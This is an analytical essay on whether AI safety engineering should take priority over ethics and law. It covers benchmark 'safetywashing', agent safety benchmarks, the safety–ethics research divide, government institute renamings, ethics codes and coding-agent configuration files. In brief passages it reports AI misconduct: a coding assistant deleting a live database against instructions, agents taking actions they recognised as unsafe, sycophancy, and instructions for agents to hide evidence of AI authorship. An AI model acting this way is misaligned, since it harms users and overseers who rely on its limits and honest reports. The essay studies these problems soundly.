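Someone can accept that robustness and safety are not enough to make AI responsible and still believe that they should come before ethics and law, either in time or in priority for money and attention. Three arguments support this view. The first is that nobody can responsibly use a system that does not work. The second is that engineering goals, unlike principles, can be tested. The third is that the worst outcomes of advanced AI would leave nothing for courts or ethicists to repair.

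### Systems that do not work

Michigan used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims, and it falsely flagged over 20,000 cases. One claimant, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) open *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* with his case and complain that even critics of AI usually assume it works. A campaigner who demands that such a system explain its decisions, or make mistakes equally often for every group, has skipped the question of whether it can detect fraud.

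Raji and colleagues argue that many AI products in use fail at their basic job. People can weigh a working product's benefits against its drawbacks, but a product that does not work leaves little to weigh and should not be on the market. They conclude that people should check whether a product works before debating its ethics. They add that performance is often easier to measure than other disputed qualities, and that regulators already have legal powers over faulty products.

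To support the first premise, they took a database of over 800 incidents and controversies that journalists had helped compile. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a technical failure had led to the reported harm, and sorted the failures into four kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Impossible task | Researchers at Harrisburg University claimed in 2020 that they could infer criminality from a person's appearance. |
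| Engineering failure | Idaho based a formula for disability assistance on records so faulty that its developers discarded two-thirds of them. |
| Failure after deployment | When someone asked Google what to do during a seizure, a language model returned advice on what not to do. |
| False or exaggerated claims | ScaleFactor sold AI bookkeeping, but dozens of human accountants did most of the work. |

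A list of incidents shows that basic failures in AI products have done serious harm, which is reason enough to check for them before launch. It can't show what share of products fail, because it leaves out the ones that work.

People have to decide whether to build a system before engineers can build it well, which is a problem for the claim that engineering should come first. For example, a better model would not fix the attempt to identify criminals by their faces. According to researchers who protested against it, the only plausible link between a face and a criminal record comes from bias in whom society treats as a criminal. Someone has to recognize this before an engineer starts work, and Raji and colleagues admit that such objections sometimes rest on philosophical or morally contested grounds.

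People also have to agree on what "works" means. Raji and colleagues find fault with three definitions. "Fit for its intended use" fails when that use is impossible. "Does what the seller claims" fails when the seller's specification doesn't solve the buyer's problem. "Meets the expectations of everyone affected" is so broad that it includes all of AI ethics.

One of their cases began in 2014, when the BBC found that some foreign students in Britain had sent other people to sit their English exams. The testing company ETS then used voice recognition to look for stand-ins. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable, and the Home Office began cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the tests that ETS called invalid, it was wrong about roughly 340 to 10,000 of them. An official who mainly wanted to catch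 cheats might say the system worked even if the error rate was near 30%, while an honest student who lost a visa would disagree even if it was 1%. Like the two hospitals that set different thresholds for treatment, they would have to settle how bad each kind of mistake is before they could agree on whether the system worked.

The functionality argument is a good reason to test before launch, but a weaker reason to do the work in a fixed order. It usually makes sense to start with whichever question could end the project soonest. A parliament can reject cameras outside prayer meetings before anyone tests their accuracy. But if a state has a legitimate reason to look for benefit fraud, testing a product on old claims may be the quickest way to find out that it is bad.

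### Whether safety tests measure safety

An engineer can test whether a delivery robot stops in time, but no such test exists for whether it respects human dignity. If effort should go where people can tell whether it is succeeding, engineering should get most of it.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) share this preference for measurement in *Safetywashing*. They list verbal arguments for and against several kinds of safety research, label all of these arguments "dubious", and propose to settle the matter with data. Their data, however, showed that many safety tests measured something other than safety.

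Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these scores that varied most from model to model. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that both rankings put the models in the same order, 0% means that the rankings are unrelated, and −100% means that one reverses the other. On every benchmark below, a higher score means a safer model.

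| What the benchmark tests | Name | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answering hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
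| Resisting attempts by people to get round safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not echoing the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, get a higher TruthfulQA score, and announce progress on safety without having done any safety work, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They compared the correlations with the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks, which was 67.5%. This comparison somewhat favours their case, because a score built from 12 tests is less noisy than a single test and so tends to correlate more strongly with other measures. Even so, a correlation of 82% is high.

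One of their results shows how strongly accuracy affects the Brier score, which Rabanser and colleagues used for AI agents. It had a 95.5% correlation with plain accuracy on one language benchmark, while a purer measure of calibration had only 20.1%. The reason is that the Brier penalty is the sum of two parts. If a model states confidence c and is right in a share p of such cases, the parts are

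(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first part measures calibration. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence has a penalty of 0 + 0.16 = 0.16. A model that is right 95% of the time but reports 85% confidence has a penalty of 0.01 + 0.0475, or about 0.06. The second model is less well calibrated but gets the lower penalty because it is more accurate.

A property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability, and users benefit from truthful answers however the developer achieved them. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should leave properties like truthfulness to improve with larger models and work on problems that will persist or get worse, such as sycophancy and knowledge of weapons. That is good advice if the trends continue, but correlations among models from one period do not guarantee that they will.

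Later work has both supported and complicated their main finding. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty separately from accuracy by checking whether a model lies under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, so a careful test can identify a safety property that does not come with greater capability.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests of the same concept ranked the models similarly. Tests of capability mostly did. Tests of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content often did not, and some correlations between tests of the same concept were near or below zero. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024. Because "bias" may cover several different things, Desai and colleagues do not conclude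 that the tests are badly made. But a model's score on one bias test is then a poor guide to its scores on the others.

They also found that accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias test that companies report for a new model, correlates more closely with reasoning ability than with results on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly.

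For AI agents, a good safety score can be even less informative. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark that shows a model records of what agents did and asks whether each is unsafe. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore catches every unsafe record, and about 52.7% of its alarms are correct. The benchmark combines these two figures into a score of 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, although all five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent.

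Wang and colleagues also compared how three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. The benchmarks test different behaviour, so the results could both be right. But AgentHarm's main score ignores whether an agent refused, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails can look as safe as one that declines. Agents can also recognise an action as unsafe and take it anyway, as *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports happened in several studies.

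These findings weaken the argument from testability, because people can easily test something related to safety and mistake it for safety itself. Once a score becomes a target, people may also raise it in ways that defeat its purpose, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, a developer can improve a model's refusal score by making it refuse almost everything. Desai and colleagues found signs of this trade-off, since models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

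Focusing on what can be measured can also narrow what people look for. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only risks that researchers had already defined, 79% relied mainly on pass rates, and only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less serious harm. The paper illustrates what pass rates miss with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model that failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones. Users also make hateful requests nearly three times as often, so the model would produce hateful content about six times as often as content about self-harm. A developer still couldn't decide which problem to fix first from these frequencies alone, because one dangerous answer about self-harm may matter more than six hateful ones.

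Researchers can test some ethical questions, so the premise that nobody can test ethics is also too strong. Obermeyer and colleagues measured how an algorithm disadvantaged Black patients, and other researchers have run experiments on whether ethics codes change decisions, with discouraging results. Testing is valuable where possible, but ease of measurement is a poor guide to a goal's importance.

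### Harms that nobody could repair

The last argument for putting engineering first is that the law could not remedy human extinction. A court can order Michigan to compensate Brian Russell, but if an AI system killed everyone, there would be no court and nobody to compensate. The argument depends on the assumptions that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe on that scale, that technical work now could make this less likely, and that ethics and law can catch up later if humanity survives. Ren and colleagues' list of dubious arguments includes a version of this one, that people should concentrate on controlling AI and worry about making it beneficial once survival is assured.

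In 2022, Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature". They argued that these fears assume the industry can make AI carry out any clearly stated goal, when many products could not do their basic jobs. That judgement is much harder to defend now that AI agents write millions of lines of machine-checked proof. The reasoning was also doubtful at the time, since a powerful system that pursued a goal nobody had given it would be dangerous precisely because it did not work as intended.

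The argument justifies serious spending on preventing catastrophe, even if the chance is small, but it is less convincing as a case for putting engineering before law. Much of the danger may come from competition, which gives each developer a reason to cut its safety work short for fear that a rival will do so and get ahead. Engineers can design better safety tests, but it may take a treaty or a regulator to make every company wait for the results. Someone who cared only about survival might therefore put law first.

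The argument also doesn't show that people whom AI is harming today should wait. They have their own claim to help, and helping them is often more likely to succeed, because the victims are known and the remedy may be as simple as switching off a faulty program. Work on present harms and work on survival compete for money and political attention, but less for people, because an official who checks benefit software could rarely do the work of a researcher who studies how to control advanced AI. If ethics and law had to wait until survival was assured, they might wait forever, because nobody knows how to tell when it is.

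### Two research fields

Disputes about whether engineering should come first are often between two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) analysed 3,555 papers to see how much the two communities discuss each other's work. The 1,775 ethics papers came from that field's two main conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so its 1,780 papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

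A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions. Integration is how far it combines both fields' concerns. The papers are divided into four groups by whether they scored high (3 or 4) or low (1 or 2) on each scale. The groups exclude 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

| | Low integration | High integration |
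|---|---|---|
| High engagement | Confrontation: 32 papers | Bridging: 59 papers |
| Low engagement | Disengagement: 95.4% of papers | Coexistence: 72 papers |

Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from ethics, and 38 of the 59 papers that bridge the fields came from safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Raji and colleagues' remarks on loss of control as an example of the confrontational approach. So although the argument that a system must work before anything else matters sounds like an engineer's, it came from the ethics side and served partly as a criticism of safety research.

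About a quarter of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers mention the other field, though mostly in passing, so the 95.4% figure does not mean that almost everyone ignores it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores don't measure motives. A paper on the inner workings of a neural network may have no reason to discuss racial disparities in facial recognition.

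Ethics and safety researchers study different things. Ethics researchers concentrate on discrimination, working conditions, the environment and people's ability to contest automated decisions, and they often involve the people affected. Safety researchers concentrate on catastrophic risk, attacks on models, agents that tamper with their own rewards, and methods for tracing what happens inside a model. Both groups worry about opaque systems, misleading benchmarks, malicious use, weak governance, and how to teach AI human values, but their aims differ even here. Ethics researchers mostly see governance as a way to hold someone liable, while safety researchers see it as a way to keep systems robust from design to retirement.

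The two fields engage with each other most often on values. About 31% of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. None of the bridging or confrontational papers deals with robustness against attack, while about 20% of the disengaged ones do. The claim that engineering should come first therefore gives priority to the technical work that the two fields discuss least with each other.

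The counts of rare types of paper, such as bridging papers, are less certain than they look. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves to check the model. Their agreement with it was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons where they disagreed and changed their own scores when the reasons convinced them. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, so the higher figures are not an independent check. The 272 papers also included only 100 of the roughly 3,370 that the model classed as disengaged. If just 2% of that group were misclassified, the model would have missed about 67 papers, more than all the bridging papers it found. Such errors would not change the broad finding that most papers stay within their own field.

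Each field also criticizes the other. Critics of safety research call it speculative, because it studies systems that do not exist yet, and narrow, because it reduces harm to a few technical benchmarks. They also call it insular. Ren and colleagues, who work on safety themselves, give this some support when they say that people often count research as safety work because of who wrote it, and that one popular topic, how to supervise AI that outperforms its supervisors, has attracted little interest outside a small circle. The charge of speculation is weaker now that models have gained abilities that critics thought remote.

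Ethics researchers, in turn, face complaints that they deny what AI can do and offer criticism without workable remedies. The dismissal of loss of control in 2022 partly supports the first complaint. The second is harder to defend, because ethics researchers have developed audits for bias and standard documents that describe a model and its training data. Among the papers that engage or integrate with the other field, 42% to 50% discuss discrimination as a risk, but only 18% to 25% work on methods for fairness. Those papers include safety papers, so the gap is not a failing of ethics alone.

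### New names and new remits

In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (February 2025), the machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng argues for replacing the term “AI safety” with “responsible AI”. Ng compares AI to a laptop, which is neither safe nor unsafe until someone uses it for something, and contrasts it with an aeroplane, which may crash if it is badly built, even with a skilled and attentive pilot. Ng therefore thinks people should ask which applications are harmful, such as fake sexual images of real people, instead of trying to make the technology itself safe. Ng also says that the 2023 AI Safety Summit slowed European AI by wasting time on science-fiction fears.

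This reverses the priority claim, since Ng puts people's choices about use before the properties of the technology. The comparison with laptops fits a model that drafts a letter for someone to check. But Ng's test for aeroplanes is whether a careful user could still have an accident, and with some AI agents one could. The coding assistant that deleted a live database had been told not to. Such systems need both well-chosen applications and good engineering, and changing the name does not alter that.

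Governments were changing the names too. As prime minister, Rishi Sunak had said that Britain's AI Safety Institute would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, The Independent reported. On 14 February 2025, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

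Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change", and a written statement to the UK Parliament said the new name better reflected what the team had always done. That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was among the critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

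The American institute followed in June, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to NIST, which houses the centre, it would be industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes Lutnick's instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre would also look for foreign influence through rival countries' AI.

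Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group, presents the new centre as continuing the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025) sees a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. The two views are compatible if the centre kept testing models but for a different purpose.

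Both governments ranked harms and put threats to national security first, but neither put engineering ahead of law as such. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) still included the risk that advanced models might cause harm without anyone misusing them. Kyle also said the ministry would deal with bias separately, through its work on AI assurance and a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. A specialised institute can reasonably leave a problem to another office if that office has the means to deal with it. The challenge supports people who develop remedies for bias and discrimination, but it does not by itself oblige any company to use them.

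## What ethics codes do

A company with no legal duty to make its AI fair can still commit to fairness by adopting an ethics code. Such a code usually has no legal force, so it can work only if the people who read it turn each principle into a requirement, make decisions based on that requirement, and change the system accordingly.

### From "AI should be fair" to a changed system

Suppose a supplier sells software that shortlists applicants for jobs as bus drivers, and its ethics code includes the principle "AI should be fair".

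| Step | If the code works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The supplier adopts "AI should be fair". | Everyone agrees, because nobody has said what "fair" means. |
| Norm | The team decides that the software must not disadvantage women. | Colleagues disagree about what counts as a disadvantage. |
| Requirement | Engineers write a test that compares results for men and women. | They test what is easy to measure. |
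| Decision | The software fails the test, and a manager postpones the launch. | The manager launches anyway, with no penalty. |
| Changed system | Engineers correct the software and repeat the test after each update. | A bus company changes the settings and undoes the correction. |

Writing the norm and the requirement is hard because fairness can mean different things. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of the men and 50 of the women hold the licence that the job requires. Software that recognises licence holders perfectly will shortlist 50% of the men and 25% of the women. This is fair in the sense that every qualified applicant gets through, but not in the sense that men and women have the same chance. To equalise the chances and still shortlist 150 people, the software would have to pick 75 men and 75 women, dropping 25 men who have a licence and adding 25 women who don't. The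 bus company could instead stop asking for a licence and train new drivers, but the supplier's engineers can't make that decision. Greater accuracy would not resolve the conflict, because the software already identifies every licence holder correctly.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explains why agreeing on the principle helps so little. Each step from principle to norm to requirement involves a new moral choice that needs its own justification, so people can all accept that "AI should be fair" without accepting any particular test of fairness. Mittelstadt calls fairness an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that people can sincerely and reasonably interpret it in conflicting ways because their political and philosophical beliefs differ. A vague principle at best lets each team adapt it to the case in hand, and at worst hides a disagreement until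 someone has to write the test.

Principles can also conflict. To remove bias, a supplier may need more data about more kinds of people, while its privacy principle requires it to collect less. Petersen (2021), in *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, asks what decision-makers should do when accuracy, privacy, non-discrimination and transparency conflict, for instance in software that helps judges choose sentences. If a list of principles doesn't set priorities, the people making each decision have to set them.

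### What reviewers found in the codes

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI, most of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. No principle appeared in all 84. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The reviewers counted safety and security under avoiding harm, so most codes already include some of the engineering view.

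The documents agreed on little beyond these headings. Under fairness, some called for preventing bias, and others for a right to appeal against decisions, equal access to AI, or attention to its effects on jobs. The proposed remedies ranged from technical standards and audits to stronger legal rights and a more diverse workforce. Data protection offices tended to favour audits, and companies mentioned discrimination much less often than fairness or bias. Few documents defined responsibility. Different documents assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or industry, and they disagreed on whether an AI system could itself be accountable.

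Later reviews covered more documents. A Council of Europe (2020) paper reviewed 116 and again found no principle common to all of them, and sharp disagreement about what to do in practice. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) reviewed 200. Counting how often a principle appears doesn't measure how much weight it is given, so a company that mentions fairness once in a list counts the same as one that devotes a chapter to it.

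In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2020) compared 22 major guidelines. Privacy and fairness each appeared in 18, accountability in 17, and safety and cybersecurity in 16. Protection for whistleblowers appeared in three, and hidden burdens such as energy use and badly paid data labelling in two. The most common principles were those for which engineers had technical fixes or could develop them. Hagendorff lists robustness and safety among the values easiest to express mathematically. Only two of the guidelines contained any real technical explanation, so most favoured engineering problems without helping engineers solve them.

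This pattern has at least two possible explanations. The people who write ethics codes may prefer problems they know how to solve, or engineers may have built tools for privacy and fairness because the public was already worried about those issues. Either way, ethics codes and engineering are less separate than the dispute between their supporters suggests.

### Why principles work better in medicine

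AI codes resemble the classic principles of medical ethics, which are to respect patients' choices, do good, avoid harm and act justly. Those principles have had a lasting influence on how doctors behave, but Mittelstadt argues that AI principles may not have the same effect, because medicine has four kinds of support that AI development lacks.

One is a common aim, since doctors and patients both want the patient to get better. Doctors also have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the patient's interests. An AI company's main fiduciary duty is to its shareholders, and the woman who applies to drive a bus is not even the supplier's customer.

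Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association published its first code of ethics in 1847 and has revised it many times since. Scandals forced some of the biggest changes in medical ethics, such as the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines with different traditions, and they may never learn whom their systems have harmed.

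Over that history, doctors developed methods for putting principles into practice. Ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents turn "avoid harm" into rules for a particular ward. Methods for designing software around human values also exist, but researchers have mostly tried them in universities, without the pressure to launch a product.

Finally, a negligent doctor can be sued and can lose the licence to practise. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest professional bodies in computing, can expel a member who breaks its code, but expulsion does not bar that person from working as a programmer.

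Hospitals also have to watch their budgets and drug companies have to make a profit, but Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation protects patients from these pressures, whereas AI had no comparable framework. That was a fair description in 2019, but it has become less accurate as governments have passed laws on AI. Medical principles work because institutions support them, so the comparison suggests that AI principles could work with similar support, which is a more modest conclusion than that ethics codes fail. Mittelstadt accordingly proposes licensing the developers of high-risk systems and placing ethical duties on companies as well as their staff.

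### Meaningless, isolated and toothless

Munn (2022) is harsher in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, and argues that ethical principles have three faults. They are meaningless because companies can define words like "sustainability" to suit themselves, and even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as sustainable. They are isolated because they enter an industry with a record of sexism and racism, and because computing degrees teach little ethics. They are toothless because breaking them has no consequences. For example, the outside council that Google announced in 2019 to review its AI projects had no power to stop any of them.

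The charge of meaninglessness is overstated, and it is hard to reconcile with the other two charges. Munn complains of a gap between principles and practice, but practice can fall short of a principle only if the principle means something. A company that knowingly rejects every woman who applies has broken "AI should be fair" on any reading. The word "fair" is vague in borderline cases, which include most of the hard ones.

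Munn has better evidence that ethics is isolated from development practice. In interviews at five companies that developed AI, everyone agreed that ethics mattered, but they all said their development practices didn't take it into account. Five companies are a small sample, but the result fits Mittelstadt's account of commercial pressure.

Munn also considers codes dangerous because they use up money and expertise that could go to better work, but assumes, without measuring, that they would. One alternative Munn proposes is to think more broadly about power and oppression, and to work with the communities that AI affects most. The other is to focus more narrowly on accuracy, audits and documentation, such as datasheets, which are standard documents that record how a dataset was collected and what it is suitable for. Hagendorff also praises datasheets, but as an example of ethics made concrete.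 The two critics therefore recommend some of the same work but disagree about whether to call it ethics.

### Testing a code on programmers

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Each participant imagined joining a company as its lead developer. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the other group that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version, and gave them a link to the full text.

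Everyone then read 11 short scenarios, called vignettes, in random order. The researchers based them on questions that programmers posted online, an earlier study of business students, and two scandals. In one vignette, a developer could take company data home on a personal hard drive, much as an engineer had taken self-driving car code from Waymo. Another resembled "Dieselgate", in which Volkswagen programmed cars to reduce their emissions only when they detected an official test. Other vignettes covered topics such as collecting user data, being honest with customers and code quality. For each one, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

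The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any vignette between those who saw the code and those who did not, among either students or professionals. The result did not change when they excluded the two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least half a minute on the page that linked to it. On the emissions vignette, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code chose to write the test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not.

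Knowing about the real scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned Dieselgate after the vignettes had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers had not randomly assigned students to know about Dieselgate. Students who follow the news may also care more about ethics, or may have recognised the trap. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the study cannot show whether knowing about it affects experienced developers.

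Hagendorff concludes from this experiment that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero". McNamara and colleagues say only that they found no evidence of an effect, and they warn that a larger sample might reveal one. By a rough calculation, groups of 49 and 56 give an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the code changes the answers of about 27 in 100 people. For the smaller student groups, the figure is about 35. Testing 11 vignettes at once requires a stricter standard of proof, which makes smaller effects even harder to detect. On the hard-drive vignette, the code could hardly have improved the students' answers, because only one of the 34 who did not see it chose to take the data home.

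The setting also limits what the result shows. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested whether a written code adds anything to that message. Participants only reported what they would do, and the imaginary company had no colleagues to consult and no penalty for breaking the code. Both critics and defenders of codes would expect a code to be weakest under these conditions.

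Research in other fields has given mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. Mittelstadt cites an analysis that combined many such studies and found that having a code alone had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. The experiment on programmers fits that finding, since the participants had read the code but nobody enforced it.

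### Ethics washing and the case for codes

Some critics believe that many codes are not meant to change decisions. Ethics washing is the practice of displaying concern for ethics to avoid regulation or criticism while carrying on as before. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", the same practice with environmental claims. According to Hagendorff, a company that publishes its own principles suggests to legislators that it can govern itself and that no law is needed. The company also gains a better reputation, and adopting the principles requires almost nothing of it.

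A code can have this effect even if its writers were sincere. But critics seldom show that a law would have come sooner without the code. Frank and Klincewicz note in *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics* that the work of the expert group behind the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines partly informed the proposal for the AI Act. Mittelstadt also allows that AI ethics could be called a success if it led to a binding framework with clear duties to users.

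Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, argues that the reaction against ethics washing has gone too far. Bietti uses "ethics bashing" to mean treating ethics as nothing more than ethics boards and company self-regulation, and dismissing it along with them. People make this mistake when they conclude that fairness is an empty idea because a company made an empty promise of fairness, since their complaint against the company assumes that fairness is worth having.

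In *In defense of ethical guidelines*, Lundgren (2023) replies that Munn's criticism is mostly unfair and misguided, and that various guidelines already include what Munn proposes instead. The review by Jobin and colleagues supports the second point, since the documents they studied recommend audits, testing, oversight and consultation with the people affected. However, recommending audits does not ensure that anyone carries them out, so Munn's criticism that guidelines are toothless still applies.

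Codes also have uses that an experiment on individual decisions would miss. If the supplier of the hiring software has publicly promised fairness, a journalist or a rejected applicant can cite that promise when criticising it. An employee who objects to a project can point to the code rather than personal opinion. McNamara and colleagues mention this benefit, citing earlier work on business ethics, although their vignettes did not test it. At Volkswagen, engineers objected to the cheating software but raised their concerns only with management. Protests have sometimes succeeded, as when Google withdrew from Project Maven, an American military AI programme, after its employees objected, though Hagendorff points out that the company may have been protecting its reputation. Mittelstadt warns that employees who speak up often face serious personal consequences, and a code that does not protect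 them does little to reduce these.

Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, warns critics that attacking AI can itself be a way for people to avoid responsibility for the values and behaviour that AI systems have picked up from them. The bus company, for example, might blame biased software for choices its own managers had been making for years.

The weakness of codes doesn't show that engineering would do better. A manager who ignores a fairness principle to meet a launch date may ignore a failed robustness test for the same reason. Boeing had plenty of engineering rules in the months before the 737 MAX entered service. Volkswagen's cheating software was an engineering success in the narrow sense that it dependably did what its designers wanted. To show that engineering works better, researchers would need to compare similar teams that rely on a code, on technical tests, or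 on both. McNamara and colleagues compared a code only with a general statement about ethical standards.

### Instructions for coding agents

Programmers now give much of their work to AI agents, so they can put ethical principles in a new place, the project's configuration file, which an agent receives along with its task. The agent then gets the principles without a person having to remember them at the right moment.

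In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) examined 40,079 such files from 8,893 public software projects. They used two language models to compare the text with the eight principles in Australia's national AI ethics framework, and found at least one ethics-related statement in 39.4% of files and 61.5% of projects. Human checks suggest that about 15% of the files the models flagged contained no such statement, and that the models missed about 11% of the files that did. Some statements that match a principle may also be ordinary good practice, such as running tests before finishing a job.

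The table compares these results with those from the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed. The studies define their categories differently, and a configuration file has a much narrower purpose than a policy document, so the ranking within each column is more informative than the percentages.

| Theme | Share of ethics documents | Share of configuration files |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 16.0% |
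| Fairness | 81% | 5.6% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 20.6% |
| Avoiding harm, or reliability and safety | 71% | 14.4% |
| Privacy | 56% | 15.1% |
| Doing good, or wellbeing | 49% | 0.6% |

Fairness drops from second place to fifth. Gao and colleagues read 93 of the fairness files closely and found that most were about translating software into other languages or making it usable by people with disabilities. One required agents to translate every new label into 11 languages. These instructions have real benefits and are as concrete as Mittelstadt could want, but none of the 93 files mentioned bias or unfair discrimination. The developers had turned "AI should be fair" into requirements by choosing the parts of fairness that fit easily into their daily work.

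Accountability narrowed in a similar way. Of 95 files on that principle, 57 required the agent to get a person's approval before acting, but only 15 called for a person to review the result. Approval alone doesn't ensure that anyone has checked the change. Transparency mostly meant that agents should explain their work to developers and report failures. Fifteen files covered whether to disclose that AI had contributed, and six of them had instructions for the agent to remove the evidence.

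In the files the researchers read, 57% of the samples named developers, project maintainers or other contributors, while only 20% named the software's users or society. This is partly to be expected, since the files exist to organise work on a project. They could also help people they don't name, because a rule against leaking passwords protects customers too.

Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents obey the instructions. An agent may lose track of an instruction in a long task, or follow a conflicting one that an attacker has hidden in a document. Developers can enforce some rules with ordinary software instead, for example by blocking access to the password file. This works for a rule like "ask before publishing", but not for "be fair", which nobody can write as a permission setting. Only 1.4% of the files with ethics-related statements were settings, scripts or similar files, although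 the method may have missed rules that developers had written as code.

### Codes that train a model

A developer can also use a code to shape the model itself. Anthropic has written what it calls a constitution for its model Claude, which explains how Claude should act and why. In a method the company described in 2022, a model criticises its own draft answers in the light of written principles and rewrites them, and the developer then trains it on the rewritten answers. This training changes the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour, so the model can follow the principles even when they are not in its instructions.

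In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) tested how far training of this general kind carries over to new situations, using older Claude models. When they trained a model to give people advice about ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training it on documents about the constitution also helped, as did training it on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training it directly on cases like those in the test raised its score on that test but did not improve its results on separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test score would have overestimated this method.

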